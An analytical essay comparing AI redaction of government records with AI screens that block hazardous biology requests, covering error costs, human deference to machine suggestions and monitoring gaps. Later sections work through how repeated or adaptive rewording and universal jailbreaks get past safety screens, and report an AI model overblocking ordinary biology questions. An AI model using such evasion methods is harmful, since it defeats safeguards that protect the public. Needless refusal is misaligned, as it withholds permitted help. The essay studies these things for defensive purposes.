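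There is some evidence that agencies face few consequences for needless secrecy. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) counts 889 freedom of information lawsuits in fiscal 2024, while agencies received 1.7 million requests the following year. Courts tell agencies to read exemptions narrowly, but the committee reports that requesters don't usually experience this. Appeals often succeed, which also suggests that agencies read exemptions too broadly, at least in the decisions people contest. Foster (2026), a US Army lawyer who writes about the reasons agencies must give for redactions, lists better government behaviour as one of the aims of transparency.

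None of this shows that fear of blame is the cause. Reviewers may think secrets are more dangerous than requesters do, or may be in a hurry. The State Department's reviewers also declassified nearly every cable they read, and in one check they wanted to release many that the model had exempted, which would be odd if fear of blame dominated every decision. Probably most cables are so plainly harmless after 25 years that even a nervous reviewer will release them, and fear of blame matters mainly in doubtful cases.

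The lawsuit example suggests that giving someone the power to object would discourage needless secrecy. In that case, a false alarm was worse for the reviewer than a miss, because the other side's lawyers could challenge it and a court could punish it. A reviewer risks little by keeping too much secret only when nobody can object.

### Records that should be open unless an exemption applies

Under the American Freedom of Information Act, officials have to release a requested record unless an exemption covers it. The advisory committee describes the courts' approach as "erring in close-call situations on the side of disclosure". If a close call means a 50% chance that the record is exempt, releasing it makes sense only if a needless redaction is at least as harmful as a wrongful release. State's test band implied that a wrongful release is ten times as harmful as a needless redaction. A program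 tuned for declassification could therefore withhold far too much if an agency used it on ordinary requests.

Agencies are now adopting AI for these requests quickly. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, relays a Washington Post investigation that found several tools in use or on the way:

- Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool.
- The Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft.
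- The Justice Department uses tools from a company called Veritone.
- The Department of Health and Human Services is developing its own, called FRED, with a contractor.

Employees still review what the tools recommend. According to a federal report cited in CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests Too Little Transparency*, almost 20% of agencies use machine learning or AI to handle FOIA requests, though not always for redaction.

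Their reasons are easy to understand. The advisory committee reports that freedom of information staff across 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% in fiscal 2025, while backlogs grew by 27%. The Department of Education lost more than half of its staff for this work. In focus groups, officials who process requests said they wished they had AI to help with redaction.

David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Health and Human Services (HHS) reports that its system made 148,813 redactions on 13,089 pages, roughly 11 per page, in about eight hours. On the pages that people checked, the system had missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. But HHS gives no count of needless redactions, the errors that Cuillier fears, so its results don't settle whether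 he is right.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has spent more than a decade litigating records requests for journalists, proposes a way to decide where AI belongs. He first asks how likely each use is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, a definition of risk he takes from the European Union's AI Act. Acknowledging a request, updating the requester on its progress and removing duplicate files are low-risk because AI does them well and mistakes matter little. Decisions at the core of the law are high-risk.

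Marshall's second step is to test whether a tool helps to release as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. Speed matters because delay also withholds information. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process simple requests. A tool that redacted slightly too much but cut the wait to a week might still leave the public better informed, and an agency could find out by measuring both the excess redaction and the wait.

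So far the government has given agencies little direction on AI. Marshall notes that the Justice Department has not issued the guidance that a subcommittee of the advisory committee called for in 2024. A 2025 White House budget office memo requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI but doesn't put freedom of information work in that category by default, which Marshall calls a mistake. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project reports that Ronald Capaldi has proposed auditing the programs and barring agencies from using the trade secret exemption to hide how contractors' tools work.

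### A model that launched with biology blocked

Anthropic made the opposite choice when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, and blocked almost all biology queries. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had found in testing that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else, and that dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

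When a screening model flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between Opus 5 and the original model, which may be small for somebody asking about a lab result. But a dangerous request still reaches a capable model, so the method works only if Opus 5 can't help much with it.

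The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, and one observer wrote that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the screen. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the screening model. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

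If the new screen is right about everything it now lets through, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were needless. Anthropic says it checked that the new screen still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate for either version. A company can reduce false alarms by building a better screen or by tolerating more misses. Anthropic says the new screen is more discerning, but outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from that.

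The company also argues that blocking biology was better than its alternative, delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, the broad screen left biologists no worse off and gave everyone else the model sooner, but compared with a launch that had the August screen, it left biologists considerably worse off. Elkan warns that people often get costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines, and here the baseline determines whether the false alarms count as a cost. Since the better screen took weeks of work, the delay seems the fairer comparison for the launch, but it would be a poor reason to keep the broad screen for a year.

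An AI company's commercial incentives differ from an archive's for both kinds of error, and both differences favour answering too much. Users who get too many refusals can go to a competitor, so false alarms hurt the company more than they hurt a reviewer of old cables. The company also bears only part of the harm from a miss, because most victims of an engineered disease would have no connection to it and its owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

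On the other hand, an attack traced to one company's model could destroy that company, and blocking requests broadly can let a company start selling sooner. Small groups of users with specialised needs may bring in too little money to matter to the company. Refusal rates on BioTIER's hazardous prompts varied enormously between models, so commercial pressure doesn't lead every company to the same threshold.

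### Whether a catastrophe justifies any number of false alarms

Even if a miss could start a pandemic, there can still be too many false alarms, because *M* is the loss from a pandemic multiplied by the chance that one missed request leads to it. Oard and colleagues similarly counted only 2% of a settlement.

Suppose that an attack would cost $1 trillion, that a needless refusal costs $1, and that 100 of a million conversations are hazardous. The developer can answer everything, block everything, or use a screen like the one in the nuclear example, which misses five of the hazardous conversations and flags 9,999 harmless ones. All these figures are invented. The table shows the total expected cost of each policy.

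| Chance that one missed request leads to an attack | Cost of a miss | Answer everything | Use the screen | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $100 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $10 million | $510,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in a billion | $1,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | $1 million |

Blocking everything is best only in the first row. In the second row, a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and blocking everything is still about twice as bad as using the screen. The two options break even at a chance of about one in five million. Anthropic's launch policy makes sense if the danger per request is high enough or the available screen is bad enough.

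Nobody knows which row is right, which is a good reason for caution but not for blanket refusal. Oard and colleagues face the same problem with events that no model anticipates. They suggest adding a safety margin, and give the example of James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that the Apollo programme would cost $20 billion when his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. Such a margin can be large, but it is finite. Treating the cost of a miss as infinite puts the threshold at zero, and the developer would then have to refuse every question that had any chance of helping an attacker, including questions from a school biology lesson.

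False alarms can also lead to deaths. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Suppose one needless refusal in a million delays a treatment, and each delay costs $10 million. The average cost of a false alarm then rises from $1 to $11 and blocking everything costs $11 million, so the screen becomes the better choice even in the first row.

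The harm from a miss also depends on what else an attacker could use. If another model would give the same help, a refusal prevents little. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its claim that Fable 5's help was available nowhere else. That claim will become less true as other models improve, so a threshold that was right at launch can become too strict even if the model and its users stay the same.

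The third condition was that the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm is the same in both fields, and it does not hold. Read literally, State's test band implies that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, while the presumption of disclosure implies that they are about equally bad. If one biology request in 10,000 is hazardous, blocking them all is better than answering them all only if a miss is more than about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio also varies within each field, since releasing an informant's name is more dangerous than releasing an old buoy's working depth, and help with a pathogen is more dangerous than help with a lab result. An AI developer can use the same formulas as a records office, but has to estimate the harm of each error separately for each subject.

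## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Experiments show that people who use a program's suggestions do better when the program is right, and can do worse than they would alone when it is wrong. The share of sensitive records that a reviewer misses therefore depends on what the program suggested, though the rule for when to pay for a reviewer assumed that this share was fixed.

### Deference, trust and inattention

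Suppose a program labels the Marigold memo unclassified because none of its words match the classification guide. A derivative classifier checks the memo and agrees, and the buoy's depth limit becomes public. If the classifier would have noticed the failed test below 400 metres without the program's label, the mistake is deference, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. But the classifier's attention may have drifted after 500 harmless memos, in which case the program may not have contributed to the mistake.

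Agreeing with a program is often sensible. A reviewer who finds 70% of secrets alone would do better by copying a program that finds 80%. But an office that already has the program gains nothing from a reviewer who copies it. The reviewer improves recall only by catching what the program missed:

combined recall = program's recall + (1 − program's recall) × share of its misses that the reviewer catches

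If the reviewer catches 70% of the program's misses and never overrules a correct flag, recall rises from 80% to 94%, but it stays at 80% if the reviewer always agrees with the program. Researchers measure this deference by comparing how well people judge items that carry a wrong suggestion with how well they judge similar items that carry no suggestion.

People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which people searching for a visual target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

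Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. They found that people want more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but that rarity has no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Document reviewers seldom get this feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem in an archive. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

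Distraction may explain much of people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This may be compatible with a higher threshold for reporting a target, since someone whose attention has drifted is likely to answer "nothing here" out of habit.

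All of this work used images, and document review might even show the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, expanded it to include milder examples. Similarly, a reviewer who hasn't seen a real secret for weeks could start seeing ordinary remarks as secret.

An office needs to know whether its reviewers miss mistakes because they defer to the program or because they stop paying attention. Hiding the program's suggestion until the reviewer has decided should reduce deference, but it won't help with inattention.

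### Derivative classifiers at Sandia

The most direct evidence on deference to the machine in secrecy work comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments with derivative classifiers there.

In the first experiment, 14 people each read 24 excerpts of about ten lines on one weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half of the 24 came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none, and the researchers varied which excerpts were in each group from person to person. Participants knew that the final decision was theirs and that nobody would mark or release a document because of it.

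The suggestions followed the style of two programs. One had learned from marked documents which terms distinguish classified text. It displayed a score and a list of terms, which it also highlighted in the excerpt. The other applied rules from the classification guide and displayed those the excerpt triggered. When it labelled an excerpt unclassified, it had no rules to display, so the reader saw only the label.

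Correct suggestions made people better at telling classified excerpts from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse. The clearest harm came when the first program's display labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and showed the score, terms and highlights as an explanation. Accuracy on those excerpts was 25% lower than without a suggestion. Wrong "unclassified" labels shown without an explanation had no significant effect.

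This result gives some reason to doubt that explanations help reviewers spot a program's errors. The highlights seem to have made the program's verdict look better supported instead of alerting reviewers to suspicious words. But the evidence is thin. If each program made half of the wrong suggestions, each person saw only two wrong suggestions from each program, which makes 28 judgements per program. The programs also differed in more than their explanations, and a significant drop in one condition but not in another doesn't show that the two conditions differ.

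People reacted differently to false alarms. When a suggestion wrongly labelled an unclassified excerpt as classified, people who correctly overruled it took longer than people who saw no suggestion. Stites and colleagues think the people who overruled it were reading closely to make sure the excerpt contained nothing classified.

The second experiment was closer to real work, but only seven people took part. Each read 5 to 14 full documents, each 1 to 113 pages long, alongside an interactive copy of the classification guide. Half the documents came with suggestions from an existing rule-based program. A reader could click a rule to jump to the passage that triggered it, or untick the rule to see how the suggested marking changed. The program's suggestions were right for all the unclassified documents and wrong for a third of the classified ones.

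Correct suggestions from the program doubled people's accuracy on classified documents and cut the time taken by 42%. The doubling implies that people working without suggestions got at most about half of these documents right. An answer counted as right only if it gave both the correct level and the correct category, such as Restricted Data. The program may have been right mainly about the easier documents, which would inflate the gain if the baseline included the harder ones.

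Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy. It was 14% higher with them than without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an 85% fall to a 113% rise, so a drop as large as the first experiment's could easily have gone unnoticed. Stites and colleagues suggest that having the guide available may have helped people resist the program's errors.

More worryingly, they also found that people who agreed with a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than people who correctly rejected one. Many offices would tell reviewers to take doubtful cases to a colleague, but a reviewer who has made this mistake wouldn't feel any doubt.

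For security reasons, Sandia published only changes from the baseline, not the accuracy figures themselves. A 25% fall could mean going from 90% to about 68%, or from 60% to 45%. The researchers invented the errors in the first experiment, and a real program's errors may be easier or harder to notice. Participants had never used the programs before and couldn't consult colleagues, which they would normally do.

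The experiments may understate how much people defer to a program, because a third of the suggestions in the first experiment were wrong, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Someone who has worked for months with a program that is wrong once in 200 documents has much less reason to, but may also have learned where the program tends to fail.

Even a 25% fall matters. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 70% of the program's misses brings recall to 94%. If deference cuts the reviewer's catch rate by a quarter, to 52.5%, recall drops to 90.5%, and the number of secrets released rises from 6 in every 100 to 9.5.

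### Inexperienced reviewers in Glasgow

British reviewers have no list of secrets to consult, so a program's suggestion might influence them more. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested this in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. Their eight participants knew politics or international relations but were not expert reviewers. After an hour's training, the participants looked for personal information and threats to international relations in real government documents.

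Each person reviewed three batches of 20 documents, and each batch contained 5 sensitive documents and 15 harmless ones. One batch had no suggestions. Another had suggestions from a simulated program about as accurate as the real ones of the time, which caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three harmless ones. In the last batch, the suggestions always matched the decisions of expert government reviewers.

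The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sensitive documents people caught and the share of harmless ones they cleared. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| | No suggestions | Imperfect program | Perfect program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's recall | – | 60% | 100% |
| Reviewers' recall | 32.5% | 57.5% | 85% |
| Harmless documents that reviewers cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
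| Reviewers' balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without suggestions, reviewers did no better than chance when judged by the experts' standard. With suggestions from the imperfect program, they did much better, but their balanced accuracy was 0.69, almost the same as the program's 0.70. An office that had these reviewers check this program would have been about as accurate using the program alone.

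However, the reviewers sometimes overruled the program. Two of the eight found four of the five sensitive documents in that batch, so each must have caught at least one that the program had missed. Three others found only two, so each must have rejected at least one correct flag. On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Even when the program was perfect, no reviewer agreed with it every time, and reviewers cleared 15% of the sensitive documents against its advice, so they would have done better by trusting it more.

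The size of the improvement is uncertain. Each batch contained different documents, so those in the batch without suggestions may have been harder. A single expert decided the correct answer for each document, although experts often disagree. The first report of the study, *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, found that the imperfect program also significantly improved F2, the score that gives recall more weight. In the longer report, which corrects for multiple comparisons, that gain is no longer significant.

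The gains in speed depended on whether reviewers agreed with the program's suggestions. When reviewers judged a document sensitive and the program's suggestion matched, they read 37.7% faster than when they judged documents sensitive without suggestions (165 words a minute against 120). When they agreed with a "not sensitive" suggestion, they were 28% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers who overruled a "sensitive" suggestion were 16% slower than they were without suggestions, and those who overruled a "not sensitive" one were 3% slower, but neither difference was significant.

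The screen displayed only a verdict and a confidence score, so the suggestions did not show reviewers where to look. Reviewers probably saved time by hesitating less or reading less carefully. That is harmless when the program is right, but they save the same time when they accept its mistakes. The confidence score mattered less than the researchers had expected. Agreement tended to rise with the displayed confidence, but no two levels differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

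McDonald and colleagues conclude that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, give them a program and leave the riskiest documents to experts. The Glasgow results show that such reviewers can work faster and make fewer mistakes with a program, but not that they would make the program itself safer.

### Making it easier to disagree

Rejecting a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. A Glasgow reviewer who thought the program had missed something sensitive had to find and highlight the passage, while a reviewer who agreed that the document was harmless only had to write a short comment.

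*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether requiring people to correct the errors they find affects how many they catch. In the experiment, 2,784 Americans checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor did. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

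Copying a number from a table is much simpler than judging whether information should stay secret, and paid online participants risk less than an official who could lose a security clearance. But the finding about effort suggests an inexpensive change that may help more than warnings or bonuses. An office could let a reviewer click once to reject the machine's decision to clear a document, and leave a colleague to find and mark the sensitive passage.

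*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that doctors rely too heavily on computer marks on medical images mainly when the marks are there from the start. The problem is smaller when the marks appear after the doctor has made a first decision. A records office could likewise ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the program's. This would lose much of the time that the suggestions save, so it makes most sense where a miss would do serious harm.

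### The misses that nobody reads

In all these experiments, reviewers received every document, including those the program had wrongly cleared. But many real systems send reviewers only the documents the program flags. McDonald and colleagues point out that lawyers searching for relevant evidence usually review only what a program has picked out.

The program described earlier flags 170 of 1,000 documents, 80 of them sensitive, and clears 830, of which 20 are sensitive. Reviewers who read only the 170 can correct all 90 false alarms but cannot find the 20 misses. Because every mistake they see is a false alarm, they may reasonably conclude that the program flags too many documents and ask the engineers to make it flag fewer, which would release more sensitive documents. If the engineers retrain the program only on documents that people have read, it never learns from its misses either.

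A random sample of the cleared documents exposes the problem. Suppose that reviewers read 83 of the 830 and find two that are sensitive. Since they read a tenth of the pile, it probably contains about 20:

estimated misses = cleared documents × (sensitive documents in sample / documents in sample) = 830 × 2/83 = 20

That puts the program's recall at about 80%. With only two finds, the true figure could be anywhere from the low 50s to the high 90s, so the office needs a larger sample. But it now knows that the program misses some documents, which it could not have learned by reading only the flagged ones.

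The reviewers who read the sample can make mistakes too. If they catch only 70% of the sensitive documents in it, they will find evidence of 14 misses on average, and recall will appear to be 85%. If they also know that the program has cleared every document in the sample, deference may cut their catch rate to 52.5%, as in the Sandia example, and recall will appear to be 88%. Greater deference therefore makes the program look better. State's checks of cleared cables would have this bias if reviewers knew what the model had decided.

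The prevalence effect should also be strongest in samples of cleared documents, since almost everything in them is harmless. Mixing in documents known to be sensitive would help with both problems. The reviewers wouldn't know how the program had classified any document, and the office would learn what share of sensitive documents they catch. If they caught 70% of the planted ones, the office could divide its estimate of 14 misses by 0.7 and get back to 20.

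Planted documents may also keep reviewers more alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets once the targets became rare again. In another experiment, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers on breast scans made people too willing to report cancer. An office that plants too many secrets, or scolds reviewers too harshly for missing them, could end up with many needless redactions.

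Agencies that use AI to propose redactions avoid part of this problem if employees read whole pages instead of only the proposed cuts. The employees would still need to check some pages before seeing the proposals.

### People and models that check AI conversations

A hazard gatekeeper's refusal usually takes effect at once without human review. Company staff may read the conversation later, but usually only if an automated system has flagged it. They are like reviewers who see only the 170 flagged documents and never the 830 unflagged ones.

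Even the flagged conversations can be too numerous for reviewers to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers at OpenAI who couldn't keep up with the disturbing material. This pressure probably encourages reviewers to defer to the machine. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on online moderation, cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on algorithms' suggestions, and their judgements came to closely match the algorithms'.

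In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account but did not refer the user to the police. Police say the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

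OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. If that is true, the screen flagged the danger and the reviewers recognised it, and the failure came afterwards, because reviewers can't correct anything without the power to act on what they find.

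The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting. Reviewers who work from flags can't investigate an account that was never flagged. They also get no flags from a screen that isn't running. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for these exchanges over 11 months, so a lack of flags from them would not have shown whether the exchanges were safe.

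Since people can read so little, companies increasingly use a second model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, in which Claude assesses the safety of every conversation right after it responds. The second stage of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, by contrast, reviews only flagged conversations. In the newer method, Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should look, and a one-sentence reason.

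Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger screening model rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is good evidence that a second check can find what the first one missed, as long as it covers conversations the first one cleared.

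The correct answers used to calculate the 78% came from another model, so the figure isn't recall in the usual sense. A harmful conversation that both models consider harmless doesn't count as a miss. Even with self-assessment, someone has to choose which conversations people read. The urgency score is useful for this because one person, spending two minutes on each, would need about eight weeks to read the false alarms from a million harmless conversations.

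With two screens, a company can estimate how many harmful conversations both have missed. Suppose one screen finds 100, the other finds 80, and 60 of the conversations are in both sets. The second screen has found 60% of the first one's cases. If it finds 60% of all harmful conversations, the total is 80 / 0.6, or about 133. The screens have found 120 between them, so both have missed about 13. This estimate works only if the screens make their mistakes independently. Two models that learned from the same policy probably miss some of the same conversations, and the number missed by both would then be higher than the estimate.

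The second model can also defer to the first. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this on computer code, where a mistaken clearance leaves a security flaw in place. In 16,572 tests, 11 model configurations from four companies reviewed code accompanied by notes in the style of an automatic code checker, some of them false. False assurances that the code contained a necessary safety check cut detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and models disputed them far more often than false assurances. When a note reported that a safety check was missing, the model often searched for the check and found it.

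Derivative classifiers in the first Sandia experiment behaved in much the same way. They took extra time over a false "classified" label, which gave them something to look for, but a false "unclassified" label with an explanation led them to miss secrets. In both fields, a false assurance that material is safe can let dangerous material out, and it also gives reviewers a reason to stop looking.

Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The wording that did best in Liu and Gao's first tests failed on new code. Having the model verify each note separately, then showing it which notes had turned out to be false, worked better. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. For another, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. A company that wants a second opinion on a conversation would probably do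 better to withhold the first screen's verdict from the second reviewer, as an archive should when it checks a sample of cleared documents.

The fourth condition, that a person catches the machine's mistakes, holds only partly for records. A reviewer who reads everything catches some of a program's misses, though probably fewer than they would without its suggestions. The condition mostly fails for hazard gatekeepers, because no person reads a request before the model refuses or answers it, and hardly anyone reads the conversations the screen has cleared. If a gatekeeper misses a third of hazardous requests, nearly all of those misses will probably reach the user.

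## Text written to get past the screen

A person whose request an AI model refuses can reword it and send it again, whereas a 1997 cable stays the same after the State Department's model exempts it. Most of the tests so far measured miss rates on items that nobody could revise in this way, so those rates may be a poor guide to what a persistent user will eventually get.

### Difficult, guarded and adversarial wording

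Some text is unintentionally hard to screen. An engineer writes "Marigold" because that is the buoy's name, and a program that wasn't trained on the code name may treat it as a flower. Jargon causes similar trouble, and scanning errors produce strings that aren't real words. The messy embassy names in the State Department's cables were a mild case of this. Because these faults aren't attempts to evade the screen, engineers can measure how often they cause misses, then clean the data or train the program on the missing terms.

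Other text is hard to classify because its author was careful. A diplomat who expects many people to read a cable may leave out a name or describe a mission vaguely. The Secret cable about a hotel booking in Egypt may be an example. Guarded wording lowers a classifier's recall because the important detail is missing. But the diplomat was hiding that detail from human readers and never found out how a program would score the cable.

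Adversarial phrasing is wording chosen to make a screen pass content it should stop. It is most dangerous when the writer can see the outcome and try again. None of the records studies described above tested adversarial phrasing. Most of their texts are older than the programs that screened them, and the authors had no chance to revise them. A requester can ask for the same file several times in different words, but that doesn't change the text of the file.

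Secrecy rules also limit feedback. According to the nuclear regulations in the eCFR, even commenting on published information that may be classified can damage national security. So an outsider who guesses at a secret should get no hint about whether the guess is right. But a user of an AI model gets a hint within seconds, because the model either answers or refuses.

The biology tasks with concealed hazards came closer to adversarial phrasing, but each task kept the same wording throughout the test. The results show how often a model detects a hazard under one disguise, but not how long it would keep detecting it if someone kept changing the disguise.

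### Twenty tries at a 5% miss rate

Suppose that a screen misses 5% of hazardous requests and that each try is independent of the others. Then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − miss rate)^tries

For 20 tries this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Miss rate | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

An archive's program with a 5% miss rate releases about 50 of every 1,000 sensitive records it reviews. An AI model's screen with the same miss rate also lets through about 50 of every 1,000 hazardous requests. But if those 1,000 requests came from 50 people who each tried 20 times, about 32 of them would get at least one answer.

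The average miss rate also hides differences between disguises. Suppose a screen always stops 95 of 100 disguises and always misses the other 5, for an average miss rate of 5%. Someone who keeps repeating a disguise that failed will never succeed. Someone who tries 20 different disguises at random has a 68% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who has learned a working one from a friend will succeed every time.

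### Reasons the risk may be lower

Real attempts to get past a screen are not independent, because one person usually wants the answer to one question and some questions are much better protected than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), people tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions past an early Anthropic screen. More than 30 of the submitted reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest.

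Suppose the miss rate is 10% for half of all questions and zero for the rest. The average is still 5%, but after 20 tries the chance of success is 88% for the first half and zero for the second, or 44% overall. The 64% figure therefore overstates the success rate for attackers as a group, while understating it for anyone whose question is in the first half.

People also learn from their failed attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises now almost always fail against these two models, and that most attacks that still work adapt over repeated attempts.

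A company can limit how many tries a person gets by closing accounts. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic has blocked users whose work could have supported biological weapons. If a company closed an account at the third blocked request, someone facing a 5% miss rate would have a 14% chance of getting an answer before the account closed, and would need seven accounts to make 20 tries.

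Closing an account after three alarms works only if false alarms are rare. With a 1% false alarm rate, a harmless user who asked 100 questions would have about an 8% chance of losing the account, even if the false alarms fell at random. At 0.05%, the chance would be about one in 50,000. This method can't stop somebody who runs a downloaded model at home, because there is no account to close.

A disguised request may also get a worse answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74% right when asked plainly, but only 32% and 49% with two kinds of disguise. Each question has four options, so 32% is not much better than guessing. A novice who got such answers about a weapon would have trouble telling right from wrong ones.

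Anthropic takes this into account in a July 2026 draft scale for rating ways around its cybersecurity screens. An attack gets a lower rating if its output is so unreliable that only an expert could sort the good from the bad. But the gap between 32% and 49% shows that some disguises damage the output much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find better ones.

Finally, building a weapon requires more than one answer. Suppose a project needed answers to ten questions, and the screen had a 5% chance of missing each request, independently of the others. Someone who tried each question 20 times would have only about a 1% chance of getting all ten answers. With 100 tries per question, the chance would be 94%, but that would take up to 1,000 requests. The screen would block most of them, and the company could notice.

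An attacker can avoid most of this work by finding a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most or all questions in a subject. The attacker then doesn't need a separate method for each of the ten answers. This is why Anthropic's tests of its screens concentrate on universal jailbreaks rather than single answers.

### Harmless items that add up

Suppose the Navy releases two memos about Marigold in different years. One gives the buoy's sinking speed as two metres a second, and the other records that its casing cracked 205 seconds after release. Neither includes a depth, but anyone who has both can work out that the buoy failed at about 410 metres.

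Compilation means combining items that are harmless on their own into a whole that is sensitive. Obama's order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that needs protection and that no single item reveals.

The nuclear rules, which FindLaw reprints, distinguish association from compilation. Association occurs when a few specific facts combine into a secret, as in the two memos, and a derivative classifier may then mark the document as classified. A compilation is a large collection, often of similar items, that gains value from its selection, arrangement or completeness. A derivative classifier can classify a compilation only if an entry in a classification guide covers it. Otherwise, the decision usually goes to the director of the Office of Classification.

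When a document is secret because of such a collection, its paragraphs are never marked separately. This makes sense because no single paragraph has to be secret by itself, but it means that a program that learns from marked paragraphs sees no examples of the problem.

The State Department's model scores each cable separately, and it could correctly rate each of the two memos as harmless. Checking every combination would be an enormous job. The roughly 97,200 cables from 1998 that State cleared based on the model's scores form about 4.7 billion pairs, and a secret may be spread across three or more cables.

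Release is also hard to reverse. Once the public has seen a declassified document, an agency can reclassify it only if the agency's head personally approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing attention to it. Once the first Marigold memo is out, the practical choice is to withhold the second. The second memo's sensitivity therefore depends on what the Navy has already released, which a program can't determine from that memo alone.

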